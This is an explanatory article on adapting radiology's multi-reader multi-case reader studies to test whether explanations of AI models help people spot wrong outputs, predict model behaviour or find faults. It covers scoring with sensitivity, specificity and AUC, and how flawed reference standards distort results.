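# Reader studies for testing whether explanations of AI models help people judge them

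## What a reader study is and why explanations might need one

A reader study is an experiment in which several people judge the same cases and researchers score their judgments against an independent record of the right answer. The method and its name come from radiology, where the people in the experiment read images. Radiology researchers use it to compare imaging techniques and to test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps the doctors who use it.

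A reader study could also test explanations of AI models. An explanation here is anything developers show a person to convey why a model gave its output, such as a heatmap over an image or a written reason. Computer scientists have devised many ways to produce explanations, but they have checked much less often whether people judge a model's outputs better with an explanation than without one.

### One study from start to finish

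In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system helps doctors find significant prostate cancer, meaning grade group 2 or higher on the Gleason scale that pathologists use. They recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. About 70% were practising doctors and the rest were in residency.

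The scans came from 360 men at four European centres, and the researchers already knew which of them had significant cancer. Tissue samples had revealed it in 122 men, and at least three years of follow-up had confirmed that the rest did not have it.

Each reader received 60 scans and read every one twice, once with the AI system's output and once without. The output was a map of suspicious areas and a score from 1 to 10. Readers saw it for half the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second. The sessions were four weeks apart, a gap radiologists call a washout because it is meant to let memories of the scans fade. In both readings, readers rated the likelihood of significant cancer from 0 to 100 and graded the scan on the standard five-point scale for prostate imaging.

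With the AI system, the readers caught 96.8% of the cancers, compared with 94.3% without it. They correctly cleared 50.1% of the men who had no significant cancer, compared with 46.7% without it. Less experienced readers gained more than experts did. The system alone outperformed the readers in both conditions, so even the aided readers did not get its full benefit.

This was a very large study. The usual size is 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (2023). A simpler plan is also common, in which every reader judges every case in every condition. van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, had 18 radiologists read 240 breast examinations with and without AI, which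 produced 8,640 reports. Accuracy rose on average. But two of the 18 did slightly worse with the AI, and the gains of the other 16 varied almost ninefold. A study with one reader could have landed anywhere in that range. (Some of the authors worked for the company that makes the system.)

Reader studies can also find no benefit. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), six readers judged scans from 100 patients and did no better with a commercial AI system than without it, but a study this small may miss a gain as modest as the one Twilt and colleagues found.

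### Scoring the readers

The same vocabulary applies to AI models with little change. A *case* is one item to judge. A *condition* is what the reader sees, such as the model's output alone or the output with an explanation. The *reference standard* is the independent source of truth, which in the prostate study was tissue and follow-up.

Suppose a model names the bird in a photograph, and a reader has to spot its mistakes. The reader sees nine photographs with the model's answers and rates each answer from 1 (surely right) to 10 (surely wrong). Some weeks later, the reader rates the same nine answers again, this time with a heatmap of the areas in each photograph that most influenced the model's answer.

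| Case | Truth | Rating, output alone | Rating, output with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | faulty | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | faulty | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | faulty | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | faulty | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | sound | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | sound | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | sound | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | sound | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | sound | 1 | 1 |

A rating of 5 or more counts as a flag. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty cases that the reader flags. It is two of four (50%) with the output alone and three of four (75%) with the explanation. *Specificity* is the share of sound cases that the reader leaves unflagged. It is four of five (80%) with or without the explanation.

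The cut-off of 5 was arbitrary, though. With the output alone, a cut-off of 7 gives a sensitivity of 50% and no false alarms, while a cut-off of 3 catches every faulty case but also flags 40% of the sound ones. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off. The area under it, the *AUC*, equals the chance that the reader rates a random faulty case as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Here, the four faulty and five sound cases make 20 pairs. From the output alone, the reader ranks 16 pairs correctly and ties one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 16.5/20, or 0.825. With the explanation, it is 17.5/20, or 0.875. In the prostate study, the readers' average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916.

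The AUC is useful because an explanation might only make people warier. If the heatmap had led the reader to add two points to every rating in the first column, sensitivity would have risen from 50% to 100% and specificity would have fallen from 80% to 60%. The AUC would have stayed at 0.825, since the reader would be no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. Radiologists often collect finer ratings than these. *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs*, a study of a fungal lung infection, gave each X-ray the score, from 1 to 100, of its most suspicious finding.

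### Kinds of explanation and their uses

A model that classifies a photograph of a mole as "melanoma" could come with several kinds of explanation. A *feature attribution* marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output, here as a heatmap over the mole. An *example-based* explanation shows similar photographs from the training data. A *counterfactual* shows the smallest change that would have flipped the output to "benign", perhaps a more regular border. A *rule* states a condition for the output, such as an uneven border together with a diameter above six millimetres. A language model could add a written reason. *Concept-based* methods look for features inside the model and give them labels that people can understand. If a feature labelled "ruler" were driving the output, a doctor would have reason to worry, because dermatologists tend to place rulers beside moles they already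 find suspicious.

Research attention and user testing have gone to different items on this list. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31%, while feature attribution accounted for 18%. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) gathered 82 user studies in healthcare, 58 of which used some form of feature attribution. Its classification scheme has no category for labelled internal features.

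People also want explanations for different purposes. In 50 of the 82 healthcare studies, the purpose was to support a decision, which often means deciding whether to accept an output. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), thirteen physicians read 750 ultrasound images with and without an AI system that displayed its verdict on each finding. The system raised their average AUC from 0.689 to 0.909, but when it missed an abnormality, the physicians agreed with it 70% of the time. A good explanation should lower that percentage without making physicians distrust correct verdicts.

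Other users will depend on the model in the future, so they need to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried yet and where it is likely to fail. Developers and auditors look for faults in the model itself, such as the one involving the ruler. Of 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned, 53% had used explanations for debugging. Only three of the healthcare studies dealt with improving a model, and one with auditing it.

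### Performance and opinion

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was written by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It defines a reader study as one in which readers interpret images for a specified clinical task and give an objective interpretation, such as a rating of how likely a disease is. It calls this "fundamentally different" from a questionnaire on whether clinicians "like" some feature of an AI model. Answers to the questionnaire are subjective and may have little to do with how the model changes the clinicians' work.

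How much people like an explanation may be a poor guide to how much it helps them. A doctor may find a heatmap clear and reassuring but still accept the same wrong diagnoses from the model, while another may catch more errors by reading a page of similar cases that she finds tedious. Opinions still matter because they affect whether people will use a tool, but they cannot replace a measurement of how well people catch the model's errors.

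Petrick and colleagues also want the result to hold beyond the particular people and images in the experiment. Both readers and cases should therefore be representative of their populations, and the analysis should allow for variation in both. A study that does this is called a *multi-reader multi-case (MRMC)* study.

Most research on explaining AI models doesn't test the explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, spent three months working with a professional librarian to build a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. The search returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. Three people scored each of those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, contained a human evaluation.

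That figure is best treated as a minimum. To pass the second filter, a title or abstract needed a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list didn't include "participants" or the common phrase "user study". The search also left out workshop papers and anything not in English. Suh and colleagues estimate that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%, but other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their 617 conference papers. They used a language model to classify the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier survey that found a share of about 20%. Between a tenth and a fifth seems a fair guess for the big machine-learning conferences, and the share is higher at conferences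 on human-computer interaction.

The tests that do exist are often weak. Suh and colleagues found many that asked people little more than a yes-or-no question about whether a method was explainable, or that compared it with an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of practitioners said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

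Only 23 of the 82 medical studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues scored how well people did the task against known answers, even though medicine has a habit of scoring readers. The review admitted only studies with a working AI model and suitable participants, so these are a fairly select group. Thirty-three studies measured understanding, the most common measure, and about 30 measured trust. Eleven measured satisfaction, and two measured reliance, which the reviewers define as willingness to hand control to the machine.

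Even "understanding" mostly meant that participants said they understood. Seventeen studies relied on such self-reports alone, although the reviewers point out that people tend to overrate how well they understand things. Ten studies measured how far people moved towards the model's answer, or how often they agreed with it. These are measures of persuasion, which is desirable only when the model is right. Many of the samples were also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies.

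The 23 studies that scored performance come closest to what a radiologist would call a reader study. But the reviewers define performance as how well people do with the prediction and explanation together. Radiology's standard comparison, the image alone against the image with AI, has the same limitation, because it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Testing an explanation requires showing readers the prediction in both conditions and the explanation in only one.

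Researchers who want to test explanations have to work out which parts of the radiology design they can keep and which they must rebuild. At least one part has to change, and there may be others. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but no tissue sample can show why a model called a mole malignant. Scans also come from many separate patients, whereas a single model may have produced every output in a set, so a reader can learn its patterns during the study.

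## What readers are asked to judge and how the answers are scored

Radiologists in a reader study look for disease, roughly as they do at work. Explanations of AI models have no single use, so researchers have to choose a task for readers, and a result on one task may not carry over to another. For example, a heatmap that helps people predict a model's outputs won't necessarily help them notice which outputs are wrong.

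### Six tasks

The table lists the main candidates. In the first five, researchers would compare readers' scores with and without explanations.

| Task | What the reader sees | What counts as correct | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | An input without its output | The output the model gives | The explanation helps people predict the model |
| Counterfactual simulation | An input, its output and a changed input | The model's output on the changed input | The explanation helps people predict what would alter an output |
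| Spotting wrong outputs | An input and its output | Whether the output is right, by an independent standard | The explanation helps people decide when to rely on the model |
| Choosing the better model | Two models' outputs on the same inputs | The model that does better on new inputs | The explanation helps people select a model |
| Finding a fault | One model's outputs on many inputs | The fault that the researchers know is there | The explanation helps with debugging or auditing |
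| Rating the explanation | An explanation, usually with its output | Nothing | People like the explanation |

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines forward simulation as predicting the model's output "regardless of the true output". If the model mistakes a crow for a raven, the correct answer is "raven". But an explanation can give the answer away. A reader who sees "uneven border, several colours" will guess that the model's output was "melanoma", even if the explanation has nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers can avoid this by showing explanations with practice cases but not with test cases.

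Counterfactual simulation mostly avoids the leak, because the explanation concerns one output and the reader predicts another. In the 2017 definition, the reader works out what change would produce a different output. Later studies more often supply the changed input and have the reader predict the result, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) did with people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the explanation's effect in two steps. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer. It then receives the explanation and predicts again. With human readers, some of the gain could come from having a second attempt, so another group should get a second attempt without an explanation.

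Scores on this kind of task can differ considerably between explanation methods. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), crowd workers got 69% of new cases right with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each output, and 41% and 46% with two alternatives. Each method had only 20 workers, and their scores varied widely.

Readers may also disagree about what an explanation implies. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human, and explains that humans live for about 80 years. It's unclear from this how the model would answer for a tortoise. The annotators therefore had to predict an output only where the explanation implied one, and precision was the share of those predictions that matched the model's output. This reduces disagreement, but it leaves hard cases unscored when the explanation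 is vague. A reader study should keep every case and make readers guess when the explanation doesn't help, so that both conditions include the same cases.

Some researchers use language models as the predictors because people are expensive, but the choice of model can change the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Explanations from models specially trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. It is hard to know which of these predictors a human reader would resemble. The subject also affects how much explanations help. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries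 but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

People find counterfactual questions harder than forward ones. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules by hand for what imaginary aliens wanted to eat and which medicines suited them. Participants were less accurate at working out whether a change to the input would matter than at predicting a recommendation, and they usually took longer. The rules were correct by construction, but an explanation of a real model may not be, so a low score could mean either that the explanation misdescribes the model or that readers can't follow it.

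Spotting wrong outputs is the task closest to radiology. It suits any explanation meant to support a decision, because a doctor who can predict that the model will output "melanoma" still has to decide whether to believe it.

Asking readers to choose the better of two models takes a lot of work to do properly, because the study needs many pairs of models. Each pair is one case and yields one answer per reader, however many outputs the reader studies, and a guess is right half the time. With only one pair, readers might all choose correctly because of some quirk of those two models.

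Fault-finding needs many models for the same reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes an auditor who has to name the bias in a model's training data and scores 1 for the right bias and 0 for any other. If auditors answer in their own words, the researchers should decide beforehand which answers count as correct. Some of the models should also be free of faults, because a reader who always blames rulers will appear skilled whenever the fault is a ruler.

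Ratings of explanations have no right answer, and untrained raters apply their own criteria. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) offers a marking scheme like those teachers use for essays. This should make raters more consistent, but they could still agree on a high score for an explanation that doesn't help them.

### Yes or no, a rating, or a location

The form of the answer affects what researchers can learn from it. *Modeling/Simulating Reader Studies* (Gallas, 2020), a set of FDA slides, treats mammogram reading as two tasks. Readers decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, a yes-or-no task that researchers score with sensitivity and specificity. They also rate their confidence that she has cancer, a ranking task scored with the AUC. For answers that are quantities, such as a predicted house price, *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) lists measures including mean squared error.

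Graded ratings, unlike yes-or-no answers, can show whether an explanation helps readers tell faulty outputs from sound ones or just makes them more willing to flag outputs. Suppose that readers who see only the output catch 60% of faulty outputs (sensitivity) and clear 85% of sound ones (specificity), and that with an explanation they catch 75% and clear 70%. With ratings, the researchers can lower the cut-off for flagging in the output-only condition until specificity falls to 70%. If sensitivity is then 75%, the readers could have got the same result by being more suspicious, and the explanation added nothing. If it's only 65%, the explanation raised sensitivity by ten points at the same specificity.

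The separation is less complete in practice. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, readers had to limit the share of women they recalled to 15% and then to 10%. Their AUC changed along with their sensitivity and specificity, although in theory only their willingness to recall should have changed. Perhaps readers who took a case off the recall list also moved it to the bottom of the rating scale, which would erase part of the ranking.

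Neither format shows whether a reader flagged a case for the right reason. In *free-response* scoring, the reader marks every suspicious spot and rates each mark. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of CT scans, plots the share of abnormalities that readers located against the average number of false marks per case. Suppose ten AI-written answers contain eight false sentences, and a reader marks nine sentences, six of which are false. She has found 75% of the errors and made an average of 0.3 false marks per answer. Repeating the calculation at each rating cut-off gives the free-response ROC curve.

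A reader can make any number of false marks, so the horizontal axis of the free-response curve has no upper limit and the area under the curve has no fixed scale. The *alternative* free-response curve uses only the false mark rated most suspicious in each case, usually counting only cases without faults, so the area under it runs from 0 to 1. Cases with many faults could still dominate the score, so *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, a study of chest X-rays, divided each case's weight equally among its abnormalities.

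### When confidence ratings mislead

The strongest criticism of the AUC comes from research on CT colonography, a scan of the colon for polyps, which can turn into cancer. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) re-examined a study in which ten radiologists read 107 patients' scans both with and without software that points out possible polyps. It focused on five of the radiologists, chosen to illustrate the problem.

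With the software, four of the five readers identified more of the patients with polyps. Their sensitivity rose by 13 to 22 percentage points and their specificity fell by 4 to 15, but the AUC fell for three of them. The fifth reader had one of the largest increases in AUC, although that reader's sensitivity did not improve.

Radiologists gave confidence scores only to spots they thought were polyps, so the researchers had to enter a zero for every patient without a score. As a result, only 15% to 47% of the patients affected the shape of a reader's ROC curve. False alarms were also rare, typically two per reader, so the statistical software had to extrapolate most of the curve. For one reader, three standard methods produced AUCs of 0.74, 0.92 and 0.95 from the same ratings. Mallett and colleagues also raised the confidence scores for another reader's only two false alarms, from 40 and 50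 to 70. This made the reader more confident in two wrong answers, but the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96.

Defenders of the AUC reply that the software only made the radiologists more willing to report polyps, which isn't an improvement in skill. Mallett and colleagues answer that a microscope also changes the threshold at which people detect abnormal cells, and nobody calls that irrelevant. However, *The Importance of ROC Data*, a letter about a different study, points out that doctors' thresholds in a reader study may differ from those they later use in practice. The choice of measure may also matter less elsewhere. In studies of screening mammography, *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve* found no systematic difference between the AUC and a measure that weighs benefits against harms.

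Tests of explanations can avoid much of this. Readers have nothing in particular to rate in a clean colon, but they can rate every output of a model, just as they rated every scan in the prostate study. Researchers can also compute the AUC by counting pairs, which requires no curve fitting. The dispute about thresholds is harder to avoid. A sensible compromise is to collect a yes-or-no decision and then a rating for each case, and to make the decision the main result if the claim is about what people will do.

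That still leaves gains in sensitivity to weigh against losses in specificity. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Interpretation*, another colonography study, used this formula:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

Here, p is the share of faulty cases in real use, and W is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Suppose an explanation raises sensitivity by 15 points and lowers specificity by 5, and W is 5. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the net benefit is 0.15 − 0.09, or +0.06, so the explanation is worth having. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time, the net benefit falls to 0.15 − 0.19, or −0.04, so the same explanation does more harm than good.

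### Opinions and automatic scores

Ratings of satisfaction or trust are much easier to collect than any of this, and they would be good enough if they tracked performance. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people judge whether an AI system had answered questions about short passages correctly. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and most also saw explanations, either highlighted words or written text. The participants accepted 95% of the right answers but caught only 52% of the wrong ones.

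Among people who saw explanations, those who performed better tended to be less satisfied (correlation −0.25), to trust the AI less (−0.38) and to find the explanations less helpful (−0.26). Participants gave highlights from a method called integrated gradients the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them had the highest share of correct judgments, at 81%, compared with 72% for people who saw highlights made by other people and 79% for the matching group without explanations. With about 15 people per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

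The correlation was negative largely because of the study's design. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50% in this study but 95% with an AI system that was right 95% of the time, so trusting people would do well with that system. The correlation may also have arisen because participants never learned which answers were wrong, so those who missed the errors thought the AI system was reliable and rated it accordingly. Either way, a researcher could not have used the ratings to tell which explanations worked.

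*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people trusted one of two decision aids more and found it more helpful, but performed better with the other. In the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues, satisfaction was more clearly related to speed than to accuracy, perhaps because crowd workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

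Automatic scores take even less effort to collect. A typical one measures how much an explanation overlaps with one that a person wrote or selected. Schuff and colleagues compared such scores with ratings from 75 crowd workers, who judged ten real question-answering systems and five artificial ones. All the systems cited sentences from Wikipedia to support their answers. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5.

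Noise could explain part of this, since only five people rated each system. But the scores for answer accuracy did group closely with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct, and no score for the explanations matched any human rating that well. Among later systems, the correlation between the official ranking score and human ratings also fell and sometimes became negative. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people start aiming for it, predicts this decline.

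The human ratings in that study were mostly opinions, such as whether the explanation helped the person decide if an answer was correct. An automatic score is therefore a weak guide to people's opinions, and their opinions are a weak guide to how well they perform.

### How much an explanation could help

A performance score is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. A gain of three points is more impressive if the largest possible gain was four points than if it was thirty. Guo and colleagues offer a way to calculate this maximum.

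One approach starts from a decision task, which consists of the possible states of the world, their probabilities, the available actions and a score for each action in each state. For example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.3, the doctor should perform the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 30%.

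The *rational benchmark* is the average score of an ideal reader, who knows how often each combination of evidence and truth occurs and always takes the best action. Suppose a bird-naming model has produced 100 outputs, 30 of them wrong. A reader scores 1 for flagging a wrong output or accepting a right one, and 0 otherwise. The only useful clue is whether the wing pattern in the photograph fits the species the model named. The pattern doesn't fit in 24 of the 30 wrong outputs and 7 of the 70 right ones.

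| Reader and evidence | Faulty cases flagged (of 30) | Sound cases accepted (of 70) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader, no evidence about individual cases | 0 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Ideal reader, photograph and output | 24 | 63 | 0.87 |
| Ideal reader, photograph, output and heatmap | 24 | 63 | 0.87 |
| Human readers, photograph and output | 12 | 60 | 0.72 |
| Human readers, photograph, output and heatmap | 18 | 62 | 0.80 |

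Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The *theoretical value* is the most that anyone could gain from the evidence, compared with knowing only how often the model is wrong. Here, it is 0.87 − 0.70, or 0.17.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part that people's own decisions don't already capture. An ideal reader who saw only the human readers' unaided decisions could do no better than copy them and score 0.72, so this value is 0.87 − 0.72, or 0.15.
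- The *behavioural value* is what people actually gain from the explanation. Here, it is 0.80 − 0.72, or 0.08, which is about half of what was available.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and output alone, such as the heatmap, adds nothing for the ideal reader. The ideal reader already knows which heatmap goes with each photograph and output, so seeing it changes none of the probabilities, and the best action and expected score stay the same. The theorem does not rule out that explanations help real readers. By the same reasoning, an ideal radiologist who sees the whole scan would gain nothing from an AI system's verdict on it, yet the radiologists in the prostate study did gain.

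Real readers fall short of the ideal reader in ways that an explanation might correct. They may miss information in the evidence. In the example, they might overlook half of the mismatched wings until the heatmap draws their attention there. Or they may see the mismatch, correctly judge that the output is probably wrong, and accept it anyway. Real readers also know less about the model than the ideal reader does, so an explanation could teach them something about how it behaves.

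The benchmark is harder to compute for real photographs because no two are alike. In a naive calculation, the ideal reader would know the truth about every photograph already in the data. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar inputs and checking the benchmark on data they held back. Study designers also choose the payoffs, and a different penalty for false alarms could change which of two explanations ranks higher.

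The calculation is also useful before a study. A small pilot without explanations would show whether readers already score close to the benchmark, in which case no explanation can help them much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations gave people almost no information they weren't already using, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one.

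They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people do badly without help. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Much of the gain may therefore have had little to do with which words were highlighted. Without the random heatmaps for comparison, all of it would have looked like an effect of the explanation.

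## Establishing the right answer

Every score in a reader study depends on the reference standard. If the standard wrongly labels a sound case as faulty, a reader who judges the case correctly loses a point. Radiologists have several imperfect ways of finding the truth. Researchers who test explanations can borrow some of these, but none shows why a model gave an output.

### How radiologists decide who is ill

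For cancer, the strongest evidence is usually tissue that a pathologist has examined. Doctors rarely take tissue samples from people who seem healthy, so researchers rely on follow-up instead, as in the prostate study. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study of 220 women, also used follow-up for this purpose, over two years.

A better scan can also serve as the standard. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans to establish which of seven abnormalities, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, were present in patients who also had chest X-rays. Some abnormalities that are clear on CT can't be seen on an X-ray, so radiologists also recorded whether each one was visible on the X-ray. With both labels, researchers can distinguish readers' mistakes from abnormalities that the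 X-ray didn't show.

Otherwise, experts have to decide. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared individual judgments, majority votes and panel discussions on 1,100 chest X-rays, with six radiologists per image, to find which method gave the most agreement and the most reproducible labels. Agreement and reproducibility are useful, but they don't guarantee that the labels are correct, because a panel can repeatedly agree on the same mistake.

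Panels are about as common as tissue in studies of AI assistance. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. Their table of the studies gives these standards:

| Reference standard | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tissue analysis, alone or with other evidence | 13 |
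| Consensus of several experts | 13 |
| One senior radiologist | 1 |
| Other criteria, such as the diagnosis at the time | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 |

Zhao and colleagues' text counts twelve panels, not 13. They judged the risk of bias from the standards to be generally low, because most studies did not use the participating clinicians or the AI system to set them. That helps, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the panel and the readers both make because the image is misleading.

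### Four ways a standard can go wrong

Many studies also lack this safeguard. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a 2023 review of studies on lung CT, found a high risk of bias from the reference standards, mostly because the people who set them knew the results of the test under study. Statisticians call this *incorporation bias*. Obuchowski (2022), in a set of teaching slides called *Recognizing and Controlling Bias*, gives the example of experts who review only the liver lesions that the readers or the AI system have already marked. The bias often favours the new technique. She suggests that experts read unmarked images instead and that the majority decision be used.

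In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, one of the two experts who set the standard broke this rule by consulting the detections of both human readers and both AI systems. This probably led to fewer missed lung nodules. But an expert who has seen the AI system's mark may be more inclined to accept a doubtful nodule.

An explanation could cause the same problem. If experts see a language model's written reasons while deciding whether its answers are correct, a persuasive reason for a wrong answer could convince them as well as the readers. The study would then score the misled readers as correct.

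*Verification bias* arises when researchers establish the truth for only some cases and the choice of cases depends on a test result. Obuchowski describes a plan to compare ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers. Only women with abnormal mammograms have the new scan and enter the study. The study therefore contains none of the cancers that the mammograms missed, so it cannot show whether the new scan would find them. In her revised plan, researchers also give the new scan to a sample of the women with normal mammograms and follow them for a year. Similarly, a researcher who checks only the outputs that users complained about will miss the plausible errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones people most need help with.

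Using different standards for different cases is another risk, because a case's label can then depend on which check it received. For example, a biopsy might find a slow-growing cancer that two years of follow-up would miss. The same problem would arise if researchers checked a model's suspicious answers against original documents but only glanced at the rest.

Researchers can also mistake agreement for accuracy. In another of Obuchowski's examples, ten software systems measure the volume of lung masses, and the researchers score each system against the average of all ten. This makes the poor systems look better than they are and the good ones look worse, because the average includes the errors of all ten. Scoring an explanation method by how closely it matches other explanation methods has the same flaw.

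### How errors in the standard change the scores

Suppose a model produces 500 outputs, 100 of them faulty. A reader flags 80 of the faulty outputs and 40 of the 400 sound ones, so her true sensitivity is 80% and her true specificity is 90%. The reference standard correctly labels 90 of the faulty outputs and wrongly labels 20 sound ones as faulty, which makes 110 "faulty" labels in all.

If the reader's errors are unrelated to the standard's errors, she flags 80% of the 90 outputs and 10% of the 20, for a total of 74. Her measured sensitivity is 74/110, or 67%, which is 13 points below her true sensitivity of 80%.

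Her mistakes may instead coincide with the standard's. Suppose she misses all ten faulty outputs that the standard misses, and flags all 20 sound outputs that the standard wrongly labels as faulty. She then flags 100 of the 110 outputs that the standard labels as faulty, so her measured sensitivity is 91%.

| | True value | Measured, unrelated mistakes | Measured, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
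| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 91% |
| Specificity | 90% | 88% | 95% |

Errors in the standard also distort comparisons between conditions. Suppose an explanation raises the reader's true sensitivity from 80% to 90% and leaves her specificity unchanged. With unrelated mistakes:

measured gain = true gain × share of "faulty" labels that are correct

Here, that is 10 × 90/110, or about 8 points. If only 5% of the outputs were faulty, fewer than half of the "faulty" labels would be correct, and the same gain would shrink to about 5 points.

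Expert panels make some of the same mistakes as the readers they are used to score. *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used chest X-rays from 50 people with lung cancer confirmed by pathology and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten experts read the X-rays, and the researchers combined their judgments into several reference standards. A majority vote of seven experts identified only 69% of the cancers, with no false alarms. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-rays.

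Ten other radiologists then read the same X-rays with and without an AI system, and Huh and colleagues scored these readings against both pathology and the expert standards.

| | Scored against pathology | Scored against the vote of seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without AI | 66.4% | 83.8% |
| Sensitivity with AI | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| Specificity without AI | 94.2% | 87.9% |
| Specificity with AI | 97.7% | 87.3% |

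Scoring the radiologists against the experts' vote made them look much better at finding cancer, because both groups tended to miss the same tumours. It also hid more than half of the AI system's benefit to sensitivity and all of its benefit to specificity, probably because the system helped radiologists find some cancers that the experts had missed, which then counted as false alarms.

The most valuable explanation would reveal faults that experts overlook, but a test that uses expert opinion as the right answer would score it lower for doing so.

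### Three questions about one output

Studies of explanations need a standard for up to three different questions, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Question | How researchers can find the answer | Tasks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output right? | Check it against the world, for example with a biopsy | Spotting wrong outputs, choosing the better model |
| What would the model output on another input? | Run the model on that input | Forward and counterfactual simulation |
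| Why did the model give this output? | Use a model whose workings they already know | Finding a fault in the model |

Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a mole with a ruler beside it as "melanoma", and a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. If cropping out the ruler changes the output to "benign", the original output was right but depended on the ruler.

Suppose a doctor sees a heatmap that marks the ruler, and she rejects the model's output. She has correctly spotted a fault in the model, but the output was right, so she misjudges the patient. A study can legitimately score either her diagnosis or her fault-finding, but the two scores support different claims. If it scores only the diagnosis, this accurate explanation will look harmful, and if it scores fault-finding, the same explanation will look like a success.

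The second question has the best reference standard in either field, because running a model costs little and the result is exact. Developers update their models, so researchers have to save the version they tested. If a language model gives different answers to the same question, researchers can run it many times and score readers' predictions against how often each answer appears.

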